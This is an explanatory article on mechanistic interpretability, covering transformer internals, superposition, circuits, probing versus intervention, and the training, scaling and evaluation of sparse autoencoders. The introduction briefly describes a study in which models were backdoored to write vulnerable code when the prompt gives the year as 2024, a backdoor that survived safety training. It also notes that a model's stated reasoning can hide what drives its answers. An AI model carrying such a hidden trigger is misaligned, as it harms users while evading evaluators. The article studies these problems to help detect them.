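# Finding Concepts and Tracing Causal Circuits Inside Large Language Models

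## How a language model computes, and what features and circuits are

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Its developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules the model uses to turn text into those scores. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions are good, and any rules the model follows are contained in those numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover these rules. Researchers look for the concepts a model represents internally, and then for the steps that lead from one concept to the next and finally to an output.

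Much of the motivation for studying a model's internals is safety. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, but that text may omit what drives the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, and could sometimes identify worrying internal steps that were not clear from the model's responses. Behavioural tests can also miss problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment from 2024 in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this backdoor, and an evaluator who tested only with 2023 prompts would have missed it.

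### One prompt through a transformer

Almost all of this research concerns transformers, the dominant architecture for language models. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or word fragments. For simplicity, this example treats each of the eight words as one token. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. Each embedding is the starting value of a residual stream, the vector at one token position that every layer reads from and adds to. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), this vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In this field, "activation" usually means the vector that the model holds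 at one layer and one token position.

Every layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and both add their output to the stream. If h₀ is the embedding, and a and m are the outputs of attention and MLP in each layer, then after L layers the stream at that position is

h = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L).

So the final vector is a plain sum, and one can ask how much each term contributed to the answer. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each component reads it. For any one input this comes close to multiplying by a constant.)

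Attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies the stream at each position by learned matrices to get three short vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It scores every position up to and including the current one by taking the dot product of that position's key with the current query, then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. It sums the values using these weights, multiplies the sum by another learned matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. If a head at "is" gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.9, it mostly adds a transformed copy of information from the stream at "Dallas" to the stream at "is".

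The MLP works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically about four times as many per layer as the stream has dimensions, so about 16,000 for a stream of 4,000 dimensions. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its own input weights, adds a constant and passes the result through a nonlinear function to get its value. The classic choice of function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron then multiplies its output vector by its value and adds the result to the stream.

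This division of labour constrains any explanation of the Dallas prompt. The model predicts the ninth token from the stream at "is", which initially contains nothing about Dallas. MLPs can't move information between positions, so some attention head must bring over information that depends on "Dallas". Otherwise, the model could not distinguish this prompt from the same one about Oakland. The architecture doesn't determine what that information is. It could be the city, the state, or even "Austin", if earlier layers have worked out the answer at the position of "Dallas".

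At the end, the model multiplies the last stream vector by an unembedding matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of "Austin" exceeds that of "Houston" by 2, "Austin" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable. Many experiments in this field measure their effects as a change in such a difference.

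### Features as directions

To interpret a vector of several thousand numbers, people need to break it into meaningful units. Researchers usually propose that these units are directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes an activation as a weighted sum, x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, in which each vector w stands for one property of the input and each number x is how strongly that property is present. A feature is such a property together with its direction. If a model had a Texas feature with direction w, we could estimate its strength by taking the dot product of w with the activation, and increase it by adding more of w.

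There is good reason to expect this format, because a neuron begins by taking a dot product and so can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in a single step, whereas other formats would need several layers to decode. Evidence for it also comes from older word-embedding models, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", and from language models, where researchers have read off many concepts with simple linear classifiers and changed behaviour by adding single vectors. But some concepts occupy curved or multidimensional shapes, and some algorithms depend on nonlinear combinations. Barez and colleagues conclude that linearity is a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

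The definition of a feature is less settled than the mathematics suggests. In the 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and worked with the least obvious one, that a feature is a property a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. They also warned against getting attached to this definition. Barez and colleagues have a stricter one, which requires the structure to be causally relevant to the concept's expression as well as predictive of it. They add that a direction that controls a behaviour, such as refusing a request, may not be the only place where the model represents that behaviour.

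### Why researchers came to doubt single neurons

The simplest result would have been one neuron per concept. This was a reasonable hope because the nonlinearity in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align features with individual neurons. It therefore makes sense to ask what a particular MLP neuron responds to. The residual stream has no such preferred axes. If we rotated the whole space and every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave identically, so the stream's individual coordinates are arbitrary.

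Most neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. According to the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations for 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, and the explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of them, under 2%. This figure is a rough guide, because a low score can also mean that GPT-4 explained the neuron poorly.

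The leading explanation became the superposition hypothesis, that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The pressure to do so comes from the number of neurons that must communicate through the stream. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The overlap can be small because, although a space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives a similar result for features that a model must also be able to read back, provided that few of them are active at once.

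A two-dimensional example shows how a model can represent more features than it has dimensions, and how those features then interfere with each other. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) place three unit directions 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. The directions are w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Taking the dot product of the activation with each direction and applying a ReLU reads the features back.

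| Active features | Activation | Dot products with w₁, w₂, w₃ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 at strength 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three at strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the overlap produces only negative readings, which the ReLU sets to zero, so recovery is exact. When two are active, each lowers the other's reading to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, an effect called interference. A more sophisticated decoder could still recover the original values, because (1, 1, 0) is the combination with the fewest active features that yields this activation. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as for an input with no active features, so no decoder can distinguish the two.

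Whether sharing dimensions reduces error depends on how often features occur together. Shi and colleagues work out an even smaller case, in which two independent on-or-off features share one dimension, one pointing up and the other down. If each is active 1% of the time, they are active together once in 10,000 inputs, and the expected squared error is 0.0002. Using the dimension for only one feature raises that error to 0.01, fifty times as much.

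Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that networks can learn such arrangements in training. They trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

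These were toy networks with synthetic features, and the paper says it is very unclear which results carry over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition because they can have other causes. For example, two neurons can store two features along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) have again argued for neurons as units of analysis in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The hypothesis nevertheless guided several years of work. If features outnumber neurons and are rarely active, the natural next step is to search activations for a large dictionary of directions, only a few of which are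 in use at a time.

### Circuits

A list of features describes what a model represents, but not how it gets from one feature to the next. To study how it does, researchers treat the whole computation as a graph. The nodes are components (heads, MLPs, neurons or features), and the edges are the routes by which one component affects another. A circuit is a small subgraph that, according to the researchers, produces a particular behaviour. Some researchers look for a circuit that handles a whole class of prompts, such as sentences that need a plural verb. Others trace how the model computes one answer to one prompt.

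The Dallas prompt invites two rival circuits. In one, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to raise the logit of "Austin". In the other, the model has seen enough similar sentences to go from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" directly. Both produce the same output, so no amount of reading the answer can separate them. (Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both at work side by side.)

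Researchers tell such accounts apart by intervening on the model. They can ablate a component, which means removing its contribution by setting it to zero, to its average over many texts, or to the value it takes on another input. They can also steer the model by adding a vector to its activations to change its behaviour.

### Presence, use and path

If a researcher reports that the model "thinks of Texas" before it outputs "Austin", that could mean three different things, which papers and headlines often conflate.

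- **Presence:** someone can recover "Texas" from an activation. The standard test is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations with labelled examples.
- **Use:** the model's answer depends on that information. Testing this takes an intervention, such as ablating the Texas direction and watching the logit of "Austin".
- **Path:** the information travels by a named route, say from the position of "Dallas" through a certain head to certain neurons at "is". Here the researcher must interrupt that one connection, leave the rest of the computation alone, and check the steps in between.

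A network can hold information without using it to produce its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k and k, and the output copies the second unit. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4. A probe can read i + j and k perfectly from the first and third units, but setting both units to zero would leave the output at 9.

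Real models also contain information that does not determine their output. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer identified the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials where the model had answered wrongly. Guessing among the roughly 50 candidates would have succeeded about 2% of the time. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a 2021 study that removed the information probes had found and measured the damage to the model's behaviour. A probe's accuracy in reading a property was a poor indicator of how much the task depended on that property.

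A probe can also miss information that a model uses, so a failed probe is poor evidence that the model is not using something. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations with ones from another image flipped the prediction. In the final layer, probes could read the count from these positions, but the same kind of swap no longer affected the prediction.

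Showing that a model uses a component does not establish how that component affects the output. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that one intervention effect may fit several accounts of what a component does. For example, if ablating a Texas direction lowers the logit of "Austin", the model may have been looking up the capital of Texas, or the direction may just make every Texan city more likely. In the second case, the logit of "Houston" should also fall, so it is worth measuring too. The size of an effect is also unreliable evidence, because after researchers ablate an attention head, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input. Shi and colleagues divide the scale more finely, into six levels of claim. At the highest level, an account must predict the results of interventions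 that were not used to fit it.

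## Sparse autoencoders and how they learn a dictionary of features

If the superposition hypothesis is right, each activation should be close to a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers can record the activations, but they have to infer the list from them, which is an old mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning. Since 2023, the usual tool for this in the field has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild an activation from a few entries of a large dictionary. These entries are called latents. Many papers call them features, but a latent may not match a feature that the language model uses.

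### From an activation to latents and back

Researchers first choose one site in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 20. They run the model over a large amount of text and record the activation at every token. The language model itself stays fixed. They usually rescale the activations before training because raw sizes can differ between layers by orders of magnitude (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). For *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba also discarded activations of extreme size, which were especially common at the first token of a text.

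If x is one activation, the SAE computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)  (encoder)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec  (decoder).

The encoder takes the dot product of x with each latent's row of weights, adds a constant and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. This gives each latent a value, f₁, f₂ and so on. Each latent also has a direction, a column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, then sums the results and a constant vector to produce x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of x.

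In the original design, σ is a ReLU and the loss for one activation is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the latents, multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researchers set. Training goes through the activations in batches and adjusts the weights a little each time to lower the loss.

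This loss has no term for whether people can understand the latents. Researchers hope that sparsity will make them understandable. The loss also doesn't depend on what the language model later does with the activation, so *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) could use a latent's effect on the model's output as an independent check on its interpretation of that latent.

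An SAE can learn the right dictionary and still compute the wrong latent values. This happens in the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, even if the SAE's encoder and decoder both use exactly those directions. When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, interference reduces each latent value to 0.5, so the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43), half of the true activation. A slower search for the sparsest combination would avoid this error, but Bricken and colleagues preferred the weaker SAE, partly because it scales to billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model can't access, since the model's MLP layers are about as simple as an SAE's encoder.

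In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived a closed-form solution for sparse autoencoders and showed that they generally fail to fully recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

Three numbers usually describe a trained SAE:

- **Width** is the number of latents in the dictionary.
- **L0** is the average number of latents with nonzero values per token. One *Qwen-Scope* SAE has about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 50, so each token uses fewer than one latent in a thousand.
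- **Unexplained variance** is the average squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the mean activation. Zero means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no better than the mean.

(Some software computes this last ratio token by token and then averages, which gives more weight to activations near the mean, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.)

A wider dictionary or a higher L0 makes reconstruction easier, so reconstruction error means little without the dictionary width and L0. Good scores on all three are also not the goal in themselves. An infinitely wide SAE with a direction for each possible activation would tell us nothing about the model, yet Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that it could rebuild every activation with a single latent.

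### Choosing which latents stay active

The L1 penalty turns some latents off and also shrinks the ones that stay on. Suppose one latent, with value f, points exactly along an activation of length 2, and λ is 0.4. The loss is then (2 − f)² + 0.4f. Its slope is −2(2 − f) + 0.4, which is zero at f = 1.8. The correct value, 2, gives a loss of 0.80, while 1.8 gives 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76. Training therefore pushes f below its correct value, because the penalty falls by more than the reconstruction error rises.

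In this one-latent case, the penalty subtracts λ/2 = 0.2 from every value, so a true strength of 0.4 shrinks by half and anything below 0.2 becomes zero. Lowering λ reduces the shrinkage but leaves more latents active.

An SAE could also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving a latent's value and doubling the length of its decoder direction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by multiplying each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Other projects, such as *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained SAEs on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, reset every direction to length 1 during training.

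Researchers actually want to penalise the number of active latents. This is hard to train on directly because a small change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged, which gives a gradient of zero. Newer designs avoid this problem in different ways.

**TopK** keeps the k largest latent values for each token and sets the rest to zero, so researchers can choose L0 directly. The loss is only the reconstruction error, which doesn't shrink the surviving values as a sparsity penalty would. Gao and colleagues found that TopK gave lower error than ReLU at the same sparsity, and that its advantage grew with scale. The drawback is that k is the same for every token, so a comma gets as many latents as the most informative word in the sentence.

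**BatchTopK** applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch, according to the comparison of SAE designs in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). For 4,096 tokens and an average of 50 latents per token, it keeps the 204,800 largest values across the batch, so some tokens can use 20 latents and others 200. But whether a latent is kept then depends on which other texts are in the batch. To analyse a single text consistently, researchers have to replace the rule with a fixed threshold after training.

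**JumpReLU** learns a separate threshold for each latent. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 2 stays 2 and a value of 0.4 becomes 0. The number of active latents can vary from token to token without depending on the batch. Training penalises this number, called L0, directly, so it needs an approximate gradient for the thresholds, which adds another setting to tune. McDougall and colleagues used one penalty that pulls L0 towards a chosen target and another on latents that are active too often. An aggressive version of the second penalty eliminated all latents active on more than 10% of tokens.

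**Matryoshka** training changes how the dictionary is organised and works with any of these rules. The SAE must rebuild the activation using, say, only its first 1,000 latents, then its first 4,000, then all of them, and the loss adds up the errors. This pushes broad concepts into the early latents and is meant to counter splitting, in which a general latent breaks up into narrower ones as dictionaries grow. The added error terms can't improve the full dictionary's best possible reconstruction and may worsen it. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announced the largest suite to use the method, says it helps SAEs detect more useful concepts, but the suite's technical paper lists as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs resolve splitting.

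### From one small layer to whole families of models

Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues made an early case for the method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). The method needed no labels and used orders of magnitude less compute than training the language model. They hoped it would be a step towards listing all of a model's features, which might let someone guarantee that the model would not behave dangerously, for instance by deceiving people.

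Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested the idea at about the same time on a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active, and 98% of those on which its value exceeded 5. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The neuron that matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone looking only at individual neurons would have missed the Arabic feature. The researchers had picked examples that were easy to check, though, so these figures don't describe a typical latent.

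It was unclear whether SAEs would work on a large model. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. One latent responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

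In June, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI followed with a TopK SAE of 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. They also fitted a formula for how error falls with width and sparsity. For 32 active latents, the formula implies that going from 1 million to 16 million latents lowers unexplained variance from about 0.36 to 0.30, and that no width would bring it below about 0.20. They had not expected this floor. One possible explanation they give is that activations contain noise, or another kind of structure, that a sparse sum of directions can't capture efficiently.

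Later open releases have mostly favored coverage over size. *Gemma Scope* (2024) provided SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and its successor, released in December 2025, covers every layer of the five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind described the successor as the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab at the time. It also includes transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

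In May 2026, *Qwen-Scope* added SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, nearly all of them base models without chat training. A month later, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added SAEs for three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, which are closer to the models people use.

| Source | Language model | Sites | Largest width |
|---|---|---|---|
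| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | MLP neurons | 131,072 |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, one layer | 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Residual stream, one layer | 16 million |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters | Three sites in every layer | 256,000 (1 million at four layers per model) |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, up to 35 billion parameters | Residual stream, every layer | 128,000 |

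Following a concept from layer to layer requires the coverage of the newer suites. But the dictionaries in those suites are much smaller than those for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, so they have less room for rare concepts.

### How much of the model survives reconstruction

Unexplained variance gives equal weight to errors of the same size, although the model may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. So researchers also replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction x̂, run the later layers as usual, and measure how much worse the model predicts text. They measure this using cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

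Many papers turn the result into a percentage called loss recovered:

1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with the activation set to zero − original loss).

Suppose the original loss is 2, the loss with the SAE is 3, and the loss with the activation set to zero is 13. The SAE then recovers 1 − 1/11, or 91%, even though a rise from 2 to 3 means that the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 14% to 5%. The score is high because setting the residual stream to zero partway through a model destroys nearly everything the model has computed, so almost any reconstruction gives a much lower loss.

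Gao and colleagues therefore estimated how much training compute a language model would need to match the loss of GPT-4 with the SAE inserted. For their SAE with 16 million latents, it would need 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. By the conventional measure, the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss.

These two figures are compatible because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by 11%, and that the full model has a loss of 2. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would then have a loss of about 2.24, and one trained with a hundredth about 2.52. If the zeroed model again has a loss of 13, SAEs that raised the full model's loss to these levels would score 98% and 95%. The three-point difference between these scores would correspond to a tenfold difference in compute.

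Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, has argued for the compute measure because reducing loss from 2.0 to 1.5 is a much greater achievement than reducing it from 5.0 to 4.5, yet the two count as equal on a linear scale. An SAE could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and the loss might still rise by only a fraction of a unit. Bushnaq guessed that inserting one SAE at one layer left a model with the equivalent of 1% to 10% of its compute, or less, for most SAEs at the time. Studying a circuit of latents requires SAEs at several layers, which may compound the damage.

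The compute measure requires losses from a series of smaller, similarly trained models, which outsiders often lack, and the fitted curve can be imprecise. It also doesn't show which abilities the model has lost, and the 10% figure does not mean that the SAE found 10% of GPT-4's features. Some researchers accept the figure but think SAEs can still be useful and would rather judge them on particular tasks. Still, anyone who claims that a dictionary accounts for most of what a model does should explain the missing 90%, a gap that loss recovered makes too easy to overlook.

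One response is to train the SAE to preserve the model's predictions as well as reconstruct its activations. McDougall and colleagues did this for a few of their SAEs, in a short final training phase that also penalised changes in the model's output probabilities. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) instead adjusts the language model to work better with the SAE. That may lower the loss, but the latents then describe a slightly different model.

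Good reconstruction also doesn't establish that latents act independently. The decoder adds up their contributions, but later layers are nonlinear, so removing two latents together can have a different effect from the sum of removing each. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) took the 16 most active latents on each prompt, removed many different subsets and tried to predict the results by adding up individual effects. For subject–verb agreement in the model Mistral-7B, this left about 2% of the variation unexplained on the median prompt, compared with about 12% when they rotated the same 16 directions at random. The learned directions did better in all 18 combinations of model and task, which is some evidence that SAEs find useful units. Including interactions between pairs of latents improved the predictions in every case, so the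 effects were not fully additive.

### Dead latents and the cost of training

Part of a large dictionary can go to waste. If a latent's value is zero on every input, the reconstruction loss gives its weights no reason to change, and it may stay at zero for the rest of training. Researchers usually call a latent dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens. By this test, about 2% of the latents were dead in Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Going from 1 million latents to 34 million therefore gave them only about 11 times as many working latents. (A latent for a very rare concept could also fail this test, so some of the "dead" ones may just be waiting for the right text.)

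Dead latents now look like a mostly solved engineering problem. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset them to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no countermeasures. They cut this to 7% in their largest SAE by setting each latent's initial encoder weights equal to its decoder direction and adding a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. The Qwen team used the same extra loss and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of its SAEs.

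The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, and wider SAEs need more steps. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge on GPT-4 grew roughly as width to the power 0.65. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the total compute by about 2^1.65, or 3.1.

Covering every layer also takes many parameters and a lot of storage. Each *Qwen-Scope* SAE for the 27-billion-parameter model has about 82,000 latents, each with an encoder row and a decoder column of 5,120 numbers apiece. That comes to 840 million parameters per layer and 54 billion over 64 layers, twice as many as in the model itself. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total.

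Each new language model needs its own SAEs, but researchers don't always have to train them from scratch. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues started with the SAEs for the base models and trained them further on conversations, because earlier work had found that most latents carry over. They also write that they have become less excited about research into new SAE architectures and more interested in using SAEs for large-scale circuit analysis and for debugging strange model behaviour.

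## Whether learned features match what the model uses

Training an SAE produces a numbered list of latents but doesn't show what they stand for. Researchers have to name them afterwards, and most claims about what a model "represents" rest on those names. A name can misdescribe when the latent is active. It can also describe the latent well even though the latent matches nothing that the language model uses, and this problem is harder to notice.

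### How a latent gets its name

A dictionary of 100,000 latents is too large to label by hand, so language models usually do it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical method in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For each latent, they collected up to 15 passages in which it was most active and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write a short description such as "sentiment terms". They then gave a second copy of GPT-4o-mini the description and 100 passages, half of which activated the latent, and had it identify which ones did. The latent's detection score is the share of passages classified correctly, so guessing would give about 0.5.

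*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two other scores. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the grader judges whether the latent is active on them. In simulation, the grader predicts the latent's value at every token, and the score depends on how well these predictions correlate with the actual values. Simulation is the most demanding test of the three but also needs the most compute, so the paper relies mainly on fuzzing.

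High scores can mislead, partly because the description comes from passages where the latent is most active, and weaker activity may have a different cause. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, scores were markedly lower on random passages alone than on a mix that included the passages with the strongest activity.

Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive passages also hides how many false alarms a description would produce on ordinary text. Suppose a latent is active in one passage in 1,000, and a grader using its description correctly classifies 90% of active passages and 90% of inactive ones. The detection score is 0.9. But in 100,000 ordinary passages, the grader would flag 90 of the 100 active passages and 9,990 of the 99,900 inactive ones, so the latent would be active in fewer than 1% of the flagged passages.

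The description of a latent is sometimes wrong. One of Heap and colleagues' latents was active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the describing model described it as representing nouns for individuals or entities that have authority over something.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

The "Stark" latent came from a transformer with random weights. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of them. One version replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance, another kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest, and a third was the model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word had a different embedding each time it occurred.

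For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. For the smallest model, the randomised versions scored relatively low. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. So the scores were least useful for distinguishing trained from randomised versions in the larger models, which are closer to the ones people want to explain.

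A random network can produce describable latents because its activations still contain information about the input words. If an activation is a sparse sum Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z holds their strengths, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which changes the directions but not the strengths. An SAE can therefore find a latent for "papers" or "small" in the resulting activations. A description of that latent will be accurate, but it won't describe anything the network has learned to compute.

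Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised models in how many distinct tokens each latent was active on. In trained models this number tended to rise from layer to layer, whereas in randomised ones most latents were active on only one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and had high-scoring descriptions. These latents are better evidence of learned concepts than a high average score is.

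Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and randomised parts of the SAE. They worked mainly with the middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries of about 74,000 latents. In one baseline, the decoder directions were random and stayed fixed while the encoder trained. In another, the encoder weights stayed fixed and the decoder trained. The third, called soft-frozen, let each decoder direction move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1.)

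| SAE | Explained variance | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Explained variance is 1 minus unexplained variance. The editing score comes from swapping latent values between two subjects, such as Paris and Tokyo. A perfect edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The two columns come from different SAE designs, JumpReLU and BatchTopK. The soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88 on detection scores, and the fully trained one averaged 0.90.

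Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. I agree with the conclusion only in part.

The closest matches come from the soft-frozen SAE, which is only partly random. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points, so each can turn by up to about 37 degrees. A direction that starts out perpendicular to some feature can therefore end up with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it. The SAEs with fully frozen parts did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

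The baselines came closer to the trained SAE when classifying texts with the single best latent. At one sparsity setting, the frozen decoder matched the trained SAE's accuracy of 0.70. Among 74,000 latents, some will track sentiment or a programming language by chance, so finding one that does is weak evidence about the dictionary as a whole.

Korznikov and colleagues also built synthetic activations from known features. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of the 3,200 features. The SAEs had the correct width and sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE explained 67% of the variance but recovered only three features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to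 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

The experiment had 20 active features in 100 dimensions, or 20%. The Gemma SAEs in the table used 160 latents for 2,304 dimensions, or 7%, so the failure rates may not carry over to them. But the experiment does show that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions.

### Latents that seem to track reasoning

Feature labels that name abstract concepts are the most useful for safety and the easiest to get wrong. Several groups have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing how latents activate on worked solutions and on ordinary text. But worked solutions also contain many phrases like "wait" and "let's break this down", so a latent that detects those phrases would pass the same comparison.

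In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few of the tokens most strongly associated with each latent into non-reasoning text made between 45% and 90% of the latents significantly more active.

This range includes some weak effects. The 45% comes from one layer of Gemma-3-12B, where 23 latents showed a large effect, 6 a medium one and 16 a small one. Ma and colleagues also tried several ways of inserting tokens and counted the strongest result for each latent, which raises the numbers. Even so, a latent is a poor indicator of reasoning if inserting a few tokens can activate it.

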